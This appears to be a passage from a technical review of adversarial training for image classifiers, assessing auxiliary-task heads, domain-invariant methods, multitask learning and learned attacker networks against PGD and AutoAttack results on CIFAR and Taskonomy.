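where $L_{CE}$ is the usual classification loss, $R_r$ rotates the image by $r$ (0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees) and $p_{\text{rot}}$ is the rotation head's output. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5. The main classifier sees only the upright image, while the rotation head sees all four versions.

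On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the extra head raised robust accuracy from 44.8% to 50.4% under both 20-step and 100-step PGD. Clean accuracy fell slightly, from 84.2% to 83.5%, so better clean accuracy can't explain the gain. The training attack raised both losses, but attacking only the classification loss worked about as well, so the benefit came from the rotation task rather than the change in training attack.

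The rotation head helped much less when added to TRADES. The combination scored 1.22 points above TRADES alone and 7.79 points above standard adversarial training, so TRADES alone was about 6.6 points above standard adversarial training. Most of the head's benefit therefore overlaps with what TRADES already provides. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from random changes to the image, and it did no extra damage. They could not test AutoAttack, which did not exist yet.

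They did test the networks trained at 8/255 on some unseen budgets, using attacks from 4/255 to 10/255. The rotation head's advantage grew with the budget. At the same accuracy, the network with the head could withstand perturbations up to 11% larger, which is roughly the difference between 8/255 and 9/255. These attacks still used the L-infinity norm.

The evidence on other kinds of image change comes from networks with no adversarial training. Hendrycks and colleagues tested such networks on 19 common corruptions, such as noise, blur, frost and JPEG compression. The rotation head raised average accuracy from 72.3% to 76.9%, while clean accuracy rose only from 94.7% to 95.5%. Accuracy rose most on Gaussian noise and glass blur, by more than 11 points each, and fell slightly only on JPEG compression. Simply adding rotated images to the training data reduced average accuracy to 63.7%.

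This is an improvement on unfamiliar images, but the corruptions weren't chosen to fool the network. Kaufmann and colleagues found that a network can perform fairly well on random distortions and still fail when an attacker chooses them, so we can't tell from the corruption results whether a rotation head helps against an unseen attack.

### A less favourable test of rotation

Ghamizi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *GAT*, tested rotation alongside two other heads. A jigsaw head identifies how an image's 16 pieces have been shuffled, and a "macro" head decides whether the image shows a vehicle or an animal. They used ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and attacked only the main classifier during training. All the attacks below had an L-infinity budget of 8/255:

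| Extra head | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.49% | 39.09% | 27.01% |
| Rotation | 56.51% | 36.13% | 13.82% |
| Jigsaw | 43.99% | 32.95% | 29.63% |
| Macro | 73.70% | 48.38% | 32.54% |

The rotation head lowered accuracy in every column, and the drop was much larger under AutoAttack. However, Ghamizi and colleagues used a different method from the 2019 experiment. They also trained the main classifier on rotated images, which is close to the plain rotation augmentation that hurt accuracy on corruptions in 2019 and may explain the 18-point fall in clean accuracy. The result is a reason for caution about adding the task this way, but it doesn't refute the earlier gain.

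The jigsaw network's 29.63% accuracy under AutoAttack can't be right if all the attacks used the same images and settings. AutoAttack includes Auto-PGD, the self-tuning version of PGD, and the network's accuracy under Auto-PGD alone was 23.00%.

The macro head did best, with a gain of 5.5 points under AutoAttack. Its task is closely related to the main one, since the ten labels already determine whether an image shows a vehicle or an animal. But the gain depended on how Ghamizi and colleagues weighted the losses. GAT adjusts the weights of the clean and attacked losses for every batch to find an update that reduces them all. With equal weights, the macro network's accuracy under PGD was only 32.16%, below that of the network with no extra head. The weighting changes the balance between clean and robust accuracy as well as between tasks, so the gain may not come entirely from the macro task.

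The choice of training attack also mattered more here than in 2019. When the training attack targeted both heads, accuracy under PGD fell from 36.13% to 24.80% for rotation and from 48.38% to 36.50% for macro. When it targeted only the extra head, accuracy was 12.22% for rotation but 41.98% for macro. Learning to resist attacks on the vehicle-or-animal decision therefore also helped the model resist attacks on the ten-class decision, which makes sense because the tasks are so similar. All of these attacks stayed within the same L-infinity budget.

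Extra tasks may be more useful when training images are scarce. In another experiment, Ghamizi and colleagues trained on all of CIFAR-10 without attacks, then fine-tuned adversarially on a tenth of it. Accuracy under ten-step PGD was 8.37% without an extra head, 15.01% with a rotation head and 32.41% with a jigsaw head, though both heads lowered clean accuracy by more than eight points.

### Making clean and attacked features look alike

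In *Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning* (DIAL), Levi, Attias and Kontorovich (2021) trained an extra head to classify images as clean or attacked from their features. They trained the shared layers to produce features from which the head can't distinguish the two.

The idea comes from domain adaptation, which tries to make a network trained on one kind of data work on another. For example, a classifier trained on labelled photographs is more likely to work on drawings if the features of the two are similar. DIAL treats clean and attacked images as the two kinds of data, or domains.

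Let $f$ be the main classifier, $L_d(x,0)$ the domain head's loss on a clean image and $L_d(x',1)$ its loss on an attacked one. DIAL-CE, one of the two main versions, uses

$$L\big(f(x),y\big) + \lambda\,L\big(f(x'),y\big) - r\,\big[L_d(x,0)+L_d(x',1)\big].$$

The first two terms train the classifier on clean and attacked images. The minus sign applies to the shared layers, which should make the domain head's loss large, while the head itself should make it small. A gradient reversal layer between them allows both to train at once:

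1. The features pass forward through this layer unchanged.
2. The domain head updates its own weights in the usual way, to become better at recognising attacked images.
3. As the gradient passes back to the shared layers, the reversal layer multiplies it by a negative number.
4. The shared layers therefore change in the direction that makes the head's task harder.

The weight $r$ starts small and grows during training. If the features contain no information about the domain, the best the head can do is assign each domain a probability of one half, which gives a loss of $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) on each image.

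DIAL-KL replaces the second term with the TRADES penalty. Removing the domain head from DIAL-KL gives TRADES, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the head.

Levi and colleagues support the design with a bound from domain adaptation. Under this bound, the loss on attacked images is at most the sum of four quantities: the lowest loss any available classifier could have on attacked images, the network's disagreement with the best classifier on clean images, a term for the conflict between clean and robust accuracy, and a distance between the clean and attacked domains. DIAL tries to reduce that distance. But the attacked domain in the bound contains examples from only one attack, so reducing the distance to L-infinity examples doesn't guarantee a small distance to L2 examples.

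### DIAL on unseen norms

Levi and colleagues trained WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with L-infinity perturbations of 0.031 and then attacked it with other norms. In the table, the figure in parentheses is the accuracy under attack divided by the network's clean accuracy:

| Training | Clean | L2 PGD, 0.5 | L1 PGD, 12 | L-infinity AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.10% | 76.82% (90.3%) | 76.17% (89.5%) | 51.52% (60.5%) |
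| DIAL-CE | 89.59% | 80.51% (89.9%) | 80.00% (89.3%) | 49.85% (55.6%) |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 76.57% (90.2%) | 75.52% (88.9%) | 53.08% (62.5%) |
| DIAL-KL | 85.25% | 76.05% (89.2%) | 74.84% (87.8%) | 53.75% (63.0%) |

DIAL-CE is more accurate than standard adversarial training by 3.7 points under the L2 attack and 3.8 under the L1 attack, which Levi and colleagues present as evidence of robustness to unforeseen adversaries. However, DIAL-CE is also 4.5 points more accurate on clean images. Under the L2 attack, both networks keep about 90% of their clean accuracy, with DIAL-CE losing 9.1 points and the standard network losing 8.3.

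To separate the two effects, it helps to write accuracy under an attack $A$ as a product:

$$\mathrm{acc}_A = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}} \times s_A,$$

where $s_A$ is the share of correctly classified images that the network still gets right under attack. This is exact as long as an attack never corrects a mistake. A weak attack leaves $s_A$ close to 1 for every network, so the network with the best clean accuracy will usually come out ahead. A strong attack leaves more room for differences in robustness to affect the ranking. Under AutoAttack, DIAL-CE falls below standard adversarial training despite its better clean accuracy.

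The largest lead Levi and colleagues report under an unseen attack is 4.7 points, with DIAL-CE at 88.88% and standard adversarial training at 84.15%. The attack was an L2 version of DeepFool, which looks for the nearest point where the label changes. But it lowered each network's accuracy by less than one point, so DIAL-CE had almost all of that lead before the attack.

The same pattern appears when the attacker builds perturbations on a separate, ordinarily trained network. DIAL-CE led by 4.4 points under 20-step PGD, but again neither network lost more than a point of accuracy. Across 18 common corruptions, Levi and colleagues report an average lead of 4.7 points over the next best method, which is also close to the gap in clean accuracy.

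Dividing by clean accuracy may slightly understate DIAL-CE's robustness. The additional images it gets right are probably harder than the rest, and so easier to attack. Still classifying 90% of this larger, harder set correctly under attack may take slightly more robustness than doing so for 90% of a smaller one. DIAL-CE's higher accuracy under these attacks is useful if a system will face only attacks this weak, but it isn't good evidence that domain-invariant features resist unseen attacks.

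DIAL-KL is a better test because its clean accuracy is only 0.3 points above TRADES's. The domain head raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.7 points but lowered it by 0.5 under the L2 attack and 0.7 under the L1 attack. DIAL-KL was also slightly worse than TRADES at the smaller L2 and L1 budgets that Levi and colleagues tried, but a little better under DeepFool. These differences are small, but they aren't evidence that the head helps with other norms.

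Even DIAL-CE's lead in clean accuracy over standard adversarial training comes only partly from the head. Removing the head lowered clean accuracy by 1.82 points, to about 87.8%, and accuracy under 20-step PGD by 2.5 points, to about 51.8%. Standard adversarial training reached 85.1% and 56.3%, but here it uses only attacked images, while DIAL-CE also uses clean ones. Adding the clean images therefore accounts for about 2.7 of the 4.5 points of extra clean accuracy, but lowers accuracy under PGD by about 4.5 points. The head recovers a little over half of that loss.

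The attacks were probably too weak to measure transfer properly. The standard network's 76.17% accuracy under the L1 attack is far higher than Croce and Hein measured with stronger L1 attacks on L-infinity-trained networks. Its L2 accuracy is also well above what they found for a smaller network. A stronger attack could change how the methods rank.

On the attack norm used in training, DIAL-KL beat standard adversarial training under AutoAttack by 1.75 points on CIFAR-100 and by 5.75 on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. But those comparisons don't include TRADES, so the penalty that DIAL-KL shares with TRADES may account for much of the difference.

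### Adding class labels to the domain head

A domain head can miss harmful changes. Suppose an attack gave every cat the features of a clean dog and every dog the features of a clean cat. If there were as many cats as dogs, the overall collection of features would stay the same. The domain head could not distinguish clean images from attacked ones, even though the classifier would mislabel every attacked image.

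In *Class-Aware Domain Adaptation for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2020) propose CADA, which adds a second output to the domain head and trains it to predict the correct class of attacked images. The main classifier's own loss covers only clean images, so the classifier depends on the shared features for robustness.

On CIFAR-10, Hou and colleagues measured much higher accuracy for CADA than for the alternatives. They used ResNet-18 and an L-infinity budget of 0.031:

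| Training | Clean accuracy | One-step attack | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.28% | 63.05% | 48.96% |
| TRADES | 84.22% | 69.54% | 54.85% |
| CADA | 86.55% | 73.93% | 71.59% |

CADA's results give good reason to suspect gradient masking. Increasing the attack from one step to twenty lowered the other two networks' accuracy by more than 14 points each, but CADA's by only 2.3. A larger budget also seemed to help the attacker very little. In a separate comparison at about half the budget, CADA's accuracy under PGD was 73.8%, only about two points higher than at the larger budget, although Hou and colleagues may have trained another network for that test.

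The result is also implausibly high for a ResNet-18. In 2023, Ghamizi and colleagues cited a robust accuracy of 66% for WideResNet-70-16, a far larger network, although that figure comes from a benchmark with stronger attacks. On CIFAR-100, CADA's lead over TRADES under PGD was only 0.13 points. Hou and colleagues tested CADA with L-infinity attacks, so even if the gains held up, they wouldn't show robustness to attacks under other norms.

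### Learning several vision tasks

In multitask learning, each head performs a task that is useful in its own right. For example, a driving system might label each part of a scene and estimate how far away it is. Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) argue in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* that such a network is harder to attack because the best perturbation for one task is rarely the best for another.

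Their argument starts from the gradients. For a small L2 perturbation, the most an attacker can raise a loss is roughly the budget times the length of the loss's gradient. Let $r_i$ be the gradient for task $i$. If the attacker wants to raise the average loss over $M$ tasks, the relevant gradient is

$$R = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} r_i .$$

Suppose that the gradients vary independently around zero and have the same average squared length, $\sigma^2$. Their cross terms then cancel on average, which gives

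$$\mathbb{E}\,\|R\|_2^2 = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{E}\,\|r_i\|_2^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{M}.$$

The typical length of the joint gradient is therefore proportional to $1/\sqrt{M}$. Four independent tasks would halve it.

Real tasks are related, so their gradients partly agree. If every pair has the same correlation $\rho$, the result of Mao and colleagues reduces to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(M-1)\rho}{M}}$$

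times the length for a single task. With $\rho = 0.5$, four tasks reduce the length by only about 21%. Even an unlimited number can't reduce it by more than about 29%.

The theory covers only an attacker who wants to damage all the tasks together. An attacker who wants a car to misread a traffic light can follow that task's gradient alone. The cancellation gives no protection in that case, so any benefit has to come from better shared features. The theory doesn't show that training on more tasks produces such features.

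Mao and colleagues therefore tested attacks on single tasks too. Most of their networks had no adversarial training, so every attack was unseen. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, they scored the overlap between predicted and correct regions from 0 to 100. The score of a network trained only for this task fell from 48.6 to 10.2 under 100-step PGD at an L-infinity budget of 4/255. An extra head raised the attacked score to 11.2. The error in depth estimates rose from 1.8 to 10.8 under the same attack, or to 9.7 with an extra head. The gains are consistent but small compared with the damage.

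A larger experiment used Taskonomy, a dataset of indoor scenes with labels for many tasks. Mao and colleagues paired each of 11 main tasks with each of the other ten and attacked only the main task. The extra task improved performance under 50-step PGD in 90 of the 110 pairs, and the average improvement over all the pairs was 10.2%. It also improved clean performance in 70 pairs, by an average of 4.7%. Part of the apparent robustness may therefore be better clean performance, as with DIAL-CE, although the gain under attack is about twice as large.

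Extra heads also helped when Mao and colleagues trained models adversarially. On Cityscapes, adding a depth head raised the overlap score from 17.05 to 19.45 under Houdini, an attack designed for such scores, and by 1.3 points on clean images. Training and testing both used L-infinity perturbations, so this experiment can't show whether robustness transfers to another norm.

### Do the multitask gains hold up?

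In *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2022) tested 935 multitask models trained on Taskonomy and found that extra tasks helped under L2 attacks, but not reliably under L-infinity attacks or at budgets above 4/255. When the attacker targeted one task, 80% of the multitask models built on the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 were more vulnerable than the single-task ones.

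The difference between norms may be due more to attack strength. Ghamizi and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 for both, but that budget allows far smaller changes under L2. In a 256 by 256 colour image, the largest L-infinity perturbation has an L2 length 443 times the L2 budget. The L2 attack was therefore extremely weak, and the gradient argument is most accurate for tiny perturbations. These results don't show that extra heads protect against L2 attacks of more usual size.

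Ghamizi and colleagues also measured robustness differently from Mao and colleagues. They used the relative rise in error,

$$v = \frac{\text{error under attack} - \text{clean error}}{\text{clean error}},$$

averaged over the images. Lower is better, but the measure penalises a network for having a low clean error. If an attack raises one network's error from 1 to 5 and another's from 0.5 to 3, the first has a $v$ of 4 and the second a $v$ of 5, although the second makes smaller errors in both cases. Since extra tasks often improve clean performance, this could make them look less useful than they are.

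Stronger attacks changed the results by more than the choice of measure is likely to. The table gives the relative rise in error for five tasks, first for a network trained on that task alone and then the range across four networks with one extra task each:

| Task attacked | PGD, alone | PGD, with an extra task | Auto-PGD, alone | Auto-PGD, with an extra task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 0.82 | 0.86–0.97 | 0.89 | 0.88–0.92 |
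| Depth (z-buffer) | 5.61 | 5.28–6.88 | 23.88 | 13.50–24.98 |
| Depth (Euclidean) | 6.40 | 5.93–8.31 | 20.15 | 15.08–26.00 |
| Surface normals | 10.82 | 7.43–9.48 | 19.02 | 12.99–17.76 |
| Occlusion edges | 22.57 | 12.93–19.29 | 81.77 | 135.4–171.8 |

The extra task helped in 11 of the 20 pairs under PGD and in 9 under Auto-PGD. Every extra task seemed to make occlusion edges (the outlines where one object hides another) harder to attack with PGD, but Auto-PGD showed the opposite. Surface normals, which describe the direction each surface faces, improved with every extra task under both attacks. An extra task therefore does help for some tasks, but PGD results don't reliably show which ones.

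Changing the task weights produced another false gain. Ghamizi and colleagues replaced equal weights with ones that earlier researchers had chosen for clean performance. For z-buffer depth with a segmentation head, this reduced the rise in error under PGD from 5.74 to 1.25, but under Auto-PGD the rise went from 17.17 to 18.27. They attribute the apparent protection to gradient masking. Their own attack, which rebalances the tasks at every step, also removed that protection.

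They conclude that the choice of extra task matters more than the number of tasks. For equally weighted tasks, they show that adding a task increases vulnerability by at most the budget times the sum of two gradient lengths, the new task's and the most vulnerable existing task's. Because this bound is never negative, it can't be used to identify a task that would make a network more robust. In their experiments, adding segmentation was the main cause of increased vulnerability to attacks on all the tasks at once.

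The choice of extra task also made a large difference in the 2023 experiments with GAT. An image-reconstruction head raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under PGD from 39.09% to 42.23%, while a depth head lowered it to 0.5%. Ghamizi and colleagues suggested in 2022 that defenders who can't test every combination choose extra tasks by their effect on clean performance, which correlated with robustness at 0.98. That correlation may partly reflect differences between the main tasks, whose vulnerabilities vary greatly. If it also holds among the extra tasks for a single main task, it would be another sign that the heads that seem to add robustness are often the ones that improve clean performance.

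## Can a trained attacker network replace the usual attack in training?

A trained attacker can replace PGD in training and sometimes does slightly better, but it seems to need the classifier's gradients. Training against attackers that receive only the image has produced classifiers with high accuracy on clean images, but PGD, or even a newly trained attacker, can still fool them. Nearly all the experiments used L-infinity perturbations for both training and testing, so they provide little evidence about robustness to unseen attacks.

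### The game between the two networks

Wang and Yu train a classifier $D_\theta$ and an attacker network $G_\phi$ together. The attacker takes an image and outputs one number for every pixel value. Its last layer applies the tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Multiplying the output by $\epsilon$ then gives a perturbation that can't exceed the L-infinity budget. The objective is

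$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; \sum_i L\big(D_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_i L\big(D_\theta(x_i + \epsilon\, G_\phi(x_i)), y_i\big),$$

with $\lambda = 1$. The first term is the ordinary loss on clean images, and the second is the loss on attacked ones. While the attacker is learning, the classifier's gradients tell it how to change its weights. Once trained, it needs only the image.

For each batch of images, training proceeds as follows:

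1. Update the attacker five times on this batch, each time to raise the classifier's loss.
2. Update the classifier once to lower the loss.

With only one attacker step per classifier step, the classifier tended to overpower the attacker. At some points in training, the attacker then seemed unable to improve, although more steps would have made it stronger. On MNIST, Wang and Yu used 25 attacker steps per classifier step.

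A second difficulty is that the two networks can keep changing in response to each other without converging. *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2020, a different group from the one behind Dual Head Adversarial Training) illustrates this with a game in which one player chooses $x$ to make the product $xy$ small and the other chooses $y$ to make it large. The solution is $x = y = 0$. If both take gradient steps of size $\eta$, $x$ changes by $-\eta y$ and $y$ by $\eta x$. This movement is always at right angles to the line back to the solution, so the players circle the solution while their distance from it grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$ with each step.

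Wang and Yu's remedy is a gradient penalty. With $F$ for the objective above, the classifier minimises

$$F(\theta, \phi) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\big\|\nabla_\phi F(\theta, \phi)\big\|^2,$$

where $\gamma$ is 0.01. The penalty discourages the classifier from moving to a place where the attacker can easily raise the loss again. In the two-number game, the gradient with respect to $y$ is $x$, so the penalty is $\gamma x^2/2$, and $x$ now changes by $-\eta(y + \gamma x)$. The extra term pulls $x$ towards zero. For small steps, the players spiral into the solution as long as $\gamma$ is larger than $\eta$. Deep networks come with no such guarantee, but the penalty at least leaves the solutions where they were, because it is zero wherever the attacker's gradient is zero.

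### How the trained classifiers did

Wang and Yu tested their classifiers with ten-step PGD, at a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/256 on the other datasets:

| Dataset and classifier | Trained against | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | PGD | 98.70% | 92.92% |
| MNIST, small network | Attacker network | 99.32% | 87.09% |
| CIFAR-10, small ResNet | PGD | 75.30% | 41.16% |
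| CIFAR-10, small ResNet | Attacker network | 91.08% | 44.28% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | PGD | 83.50% | 60.15% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | Attacker network | 91.32% | 49.55% |
| CIFAR-100, wide ResNet | PGD | 66.68% | 38.36% |
| CIFAR-100, wide ResNet | Attacker network | 80.21% | 30.27% |

Training with the attacker network gives higher clean accuracy in every comparison but higher robust accuracy in only one, on the small CIFAR-10 classifier. Even there, the gain comes mostly from higher clean accuracy. Of the images each classifier gets right without an attack, the attacker-trained one gets about 49% right under PGD, compared with about 55% for the PGD-trained one. With the wide ResNet, PGD training leads by more than ten points.

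In another experiment, Wang and Yu trained the small CIFAR-10 classifier against four kinds of attacker network, and its accuracy under PGD ranged from 33.4% to 37.7%. One of the four had the same design as the attacker in the main experiment, but the classifier scored 33.4%, compared with 44.3% in the main experiment. Wang and Yu say that step sizes and the number of iterations seemed to matter more than the attacker's architecture. If those choices can change the result by 11 points, the three-point lead is weak evidence that the method itself is better.

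Wang and Yu present their method mainly as a defence against black-box attackers, who build perturbations on a copy of the network. On the small CIFAR-10 classifier, accuracy under PGD depended on how the copy had been trained:

| Copy trained with | PGD-trained classifier | Attacker-trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74.23% | 79.48% |
| PGD | 55.72% | 74.04% |
| Attacker network | 73.09% | 66.74% |

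Each classifier did worst when the copy was trained with that classifier's own method, so hiding the method would help the defender. When the copy had no defence, the attacker-trained classifier led by five points, down from almost 16 on clean images.

### What an attacker shared by all images misses

Unlike PGD, which treats each image separately, an attacker network has to produce all its perturbations with one set of weights. Every perturbation it can produce is also available to an unrestricted search, so

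$$\max_\phi \frac{1}{n}\sum_i L\big(D_\theta(x_i + \epsilon G_\phi(x_i)), y_i\big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_{\delta_i \in S} L\big(D_\theta(x_i + \delta_i), y_i\big).$$

The difference between the two sides is the damage that a permitted attack could do but that the classifier is never trained against. Its size depends on the classifier.

Wang and Yu's best attacker lowered an undefended network's accuracy from 91.59% to 6.08%, close to the 1.32% that PGD left. Attackers that didn't receive the image also lowered accuracy substantially. One that received only the correct label, and so learned just ten perturbations, lowered it to 11.17%. Another, which turned random numbers into perturbations, lowered it to 45.27%.

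In *NAG*, Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017) had found the same weakness on ImageNet. Their attacker turned ten random numbers into a perturbation of at most 10/255, without using the image. Across seven undefended networks, these perturbations changed the predicted label of 78% to 96% of test images on average. Undefended networks evidently have weaknesses that apply to most images, and these are the easiest for an attacker network to learn.

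PGD training seems to remove most of the weaknesses that attacker networks exploit. Attackers that Wang and Yu had trained on the undefended network lowered a PGD-trained network's accuracy only from 75.71% to about 75%. This test was a little unfair because the attackers had learned to fool a different classifier. But attackers trained directly against a PGD-trained network still lowered its accuracy only from 75.30% to between 70.15% and 74.13%. Ten-step PGD lowered it to 41.16%, so on at least 29% of the images, PGD found an error that the best attacker network missed.

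The best attacker in that test used only ten perturbations. It had the advantage of knowing the correct label, but the result suggests that the attackers that saw the image learned little about its particular weak points. Training against an attacker like this can remove weaknesses that a classifier shows across many images, but it helps much less after that.

The classifier may not even be safe from attackers of the same design. Wang and Yu trained a new attacker against their finished CIFAR-10 classifier, and accuracy fell from 91.08% to 53.68%. An adversary can always train a new attacker this way, because the defender has to finalize the classifier's weights first.

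### Resisting one attack and failing against the next

Hamm and Mehra (2017) demonstrate this problem in a simpler setting in *Machine vs Machine*. They attacked an MNIST classifier with the one-step gradient attack, retrained it on a mixture of clean and attacked images, then attacked the new classifier and repeated the cycle. At the smallest attack budget, the first retrained classifier had an error rate of 1.0% on the attack it had trained on and 40.4% on the new attack against it. Retraining on the second attack cut that 40.4% to 0.9%, but the classifier forgot how to handle the first attack, and its error there rose back to 31.1%.

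After 80 rounds, a new attack still caused an error rate of 11.7%. Recomputing the attack at every training step, as PGD training does, worked much better. With a gradient penalty added, the highest error rate under any of these one-step attacks was 2.5%.

That classifier was still weak against a different kind of attacker. Hamm and Mehra trained a small attacker network with three layers of 300 units, which received both the image and its label. This network raised the classifier's error to 49.8% at the same L-infinity budget.

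They then trained classifiers against the attacker network instead. On MNIST, robustness carried over fairly well at the smallest budget, with an error of 1.0% under a newly trained attacker network and 5.8% under the one-step attack. On CIFAR-10 it hardly carried over at all:

| CIFAR-10 classifier | One-step attack, smallest budget | One-step attack, largest budget |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 76.6% error | 82.3% error |
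| Trained against an attacker network | 73.1% error | 77.5% error |

A single gradient step defeated the second classifier, although the defence looked almost perfect when tested only against a newly trained attacker network with the same norm and budget. Under that network, the classifier's error was only 23.9% at the smallest budget and 26.6% at the largest, compared with 22.2% for the undefended classifier with no attack.

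In these experiments, the effect of the gradient penalty depended on the attack budget. At the largest MNIST budget, a classifier trained without the penalty had an error of 89.7% under a new attacker network, compared with 36.4% for one trained with it. At the two smallest budgets, the penalty made almost no difference.

### Giving the attacker the classifier's gradients

An attacker network can also receive the gradient of the loss as an input, as in Lee, Han and Lee's Generative Adversarial Trainer (2017), one of the earliest defences of this kind. Wang and Yu object that using the gradient complicates training, because the attacker's input then depends on the classifier's weights. They also object that the two networks in that method don't optimise a single shared objective.

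Jiang and colleagues tested what the gradient adds. They compared an attacker that sees only the image with one that also sees the gradient. A third version takes two steps: it perturbs the image, computes a new gradient there and runs the same network again. The classifier was WideResNet-34-10, and the L-infinity budget on CIFAR-10 was 0.031:

| Trained against | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | Seconds per epoch |
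|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.30% | 47.04% | 1,311 |
| Attacker with image only | 94.53% | 0.01% | 294 |
| Attacker with image and gradient | 85.84% | 51.17% | 618 |
| The same attacker, two steps | 85.35% | 54.32% | 805 |

The image-only attacker gave no protection, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to unstable training. Wang and Yu got 44.28% with the same type of input, but the experiments differ in too many ways to count as a replication. Jiang and colleagues used a much larger classifier and no gradient penalty. The two results suggest that an image-only attacker needs careful stabilising to be useful.

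The apparent gain over PGD depends on a weak baseline. Jiang and colleagues took the 47.04% from Mądry and colleagues instead of training their own network. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *LAS-AT*, later trained the same architecture with PGD, stopping before robustness began to fall. Their network scored 55.08% under 20-step PGD, slightly above the two-step attacker's 54.32%. On CIFAR-100, Jiang and colleagues did train their own baseline, and the two-step attacker beat it by 31.03% to 23.75%, but Jia and colleagues got 31.69% from PGD training. The two-step attacker's more secure advantage is that it needs about 40% less time per epoch.

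Jiang and colleagues also combined their attacker with adversarial interpolation training, which alters each image's features and label using another image. The resulting network seemed to classify 80.87% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under 20-step PGD. Under the CW attack, which uses a loss devised by Carlini and Wagner, accuracy fell to 73.46%. Both figures are hard to believe, because the best AutoAttack result without extra data that Jia and colleagues cited two years later was 57.20%, for a much larger network.

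Results were less favourable when another learned attacker, L2L-DA (Jang et al., 2019), was re-tested. L2L-DA feeds random noise to the attacker along with the image and its gradient, to make the perturbations more varied. Xiong and Hsieh (2020) ran its published code for comparison in *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*. Under the strongest of five attacks, a wide ResNet trained with L2L-DA had an accuracy of 44.19%, compared with 45.13% for PGD training. The gap was larger on VGG-16, an older design, where L2L-DA reached 34.27% and PGD training 40.75%.

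### Learning the update rule

Xiong and Hsieh blame the size of such attackers. L2L-DA's attacker has 500,944 parameters and processes the whole image, which makes it hard to train. Their own attacker has 120 parameters. It keeps the structure of PGD, with ten gradient steps and a projection after each, and learns only how far to move each pixel value given its gradient.

The learned rule is a recurrent network, meaning that it carries a memory from one step to the next. For each pixel value, the memory $h$ is a list of ten numbers. With $g$ for the gradient and $\delta$ for the change to the pixel value, the rule is

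$$h \leftarrow \tanh(U g + W h), \qquad \delta = \tanh(V h).$$

$U$ and $V$ contain ten weights each and $W$ contains 100, and every pixel value uses the same 120 weights. Xiong and Hsieh left out the constant terms that such networks normally have, because they would keep pushing the image away from a maximum even after the gradient reached zero. The attacker is trained to raise the loss at all ten steps, with later steps counting more.

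The gains were small but consistent. The table gives each CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under the strongest of the attacks they tried, all of them within an L-infinity budget of 8/255:

| Classifier and objective | PGD | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, standard | 40.75% | 42.89% |
| VGG-16, TRADES | 45.94% | 47.23% |
| Wide ResNet, standard | 45.13% | 45.98% |
| Wide ResNet, TRADES | 52.68% | 54.11% |

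Training took about twice as long. The evaluation didn't include AutoAttack, which was new at the time, so the gains of one or two points could change under it.

The learned rule's performance as an attack helps explain why it doesn't add more to training. On the PGD-trained VGG-16, accuracy was 42.32% after ten steps of ordinary PGD and 41.07% after ten learned steps. It fell to 40.75% after 100 steps of PGD and 40.70% after 40 learned steps, so the learned rule finds about as many errors in fewer steps. If ten-step PGD already comes within two points of the best attack available, a better search can add little to training.

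### Learning the settings of PGD

LAS-AT goes further and leaves PGD unchanged. A second network, the strategy network, takes each training image as input and sets the step size (1/255 to 6/255), number of steps (3 to 15) and budget (3/255 to 15/255) that PGD uses to attack it.

Gradients can't pass through a choice such as the number of steps, so Jia and colleagues train the strategy network by reinforcement learning. It tries settings, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat choices that scored well. The score has three parts:

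- The classifier's loss on the attacked image, which rewards strong attacks.
- The classifier's resistance to a standard PGD attack after it has taken one training step on that image.
- Its performance on the clean image after the same step.

The last two also reward the strategy network for attacks that help the classifier learn something useful. Adding them to the first raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.06% to 49.89%.

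Jia and colleagues added the strategy network to three existing methods. One of these, AWP, perturbs the classifier's weights as well as its images during training. On CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-34-10, they measured:

| Method | Clean, original | Clean, with LAS | AutoAttack, original | AutoAttack, with LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.17% | 86.23% | 51.69% | 53.58% |
| TRADES | 85.72% | 85.24% | 53.40% | 54.15% |
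| AWP | 85.57% | 87.74% | 53.90% | 55.52% |

On CIFAR-100, the gains under AutoAttack were 1.2 to 2.2 points. These are the most convincing results for any learned attacker because they use AutoAttack and well-trained baselines. Training time rose moderately, from 261 to 365 minutes on ResNet-18.

The strategy network chose budgets across the whole range early in training and mostly large ones later. Some earlier methods also moved from weak to strong attacks, but on a schedule set by hand. Part of the benefit may come from training at budgets above the test budget of 8/255. This probably doesn't explain all of it, since LAS-AT also beat random search and two automatic methods that chose from the same ranges.

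### An attacker that sees only random numbers

In contrast, the attacker in *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (Baytaş and Deb, 2021) generates a perturbation from 640 random numbers, without receiving the image or its gradient. Baytaş and Deb argue that an attacker given the image can get stuck producing one narrow kind of change, while random inputs should keep the perturbations varied. They also remove the tanh layer, which pushed most values to the edge of the perturbation budget, and instead clip any values that exceed it.

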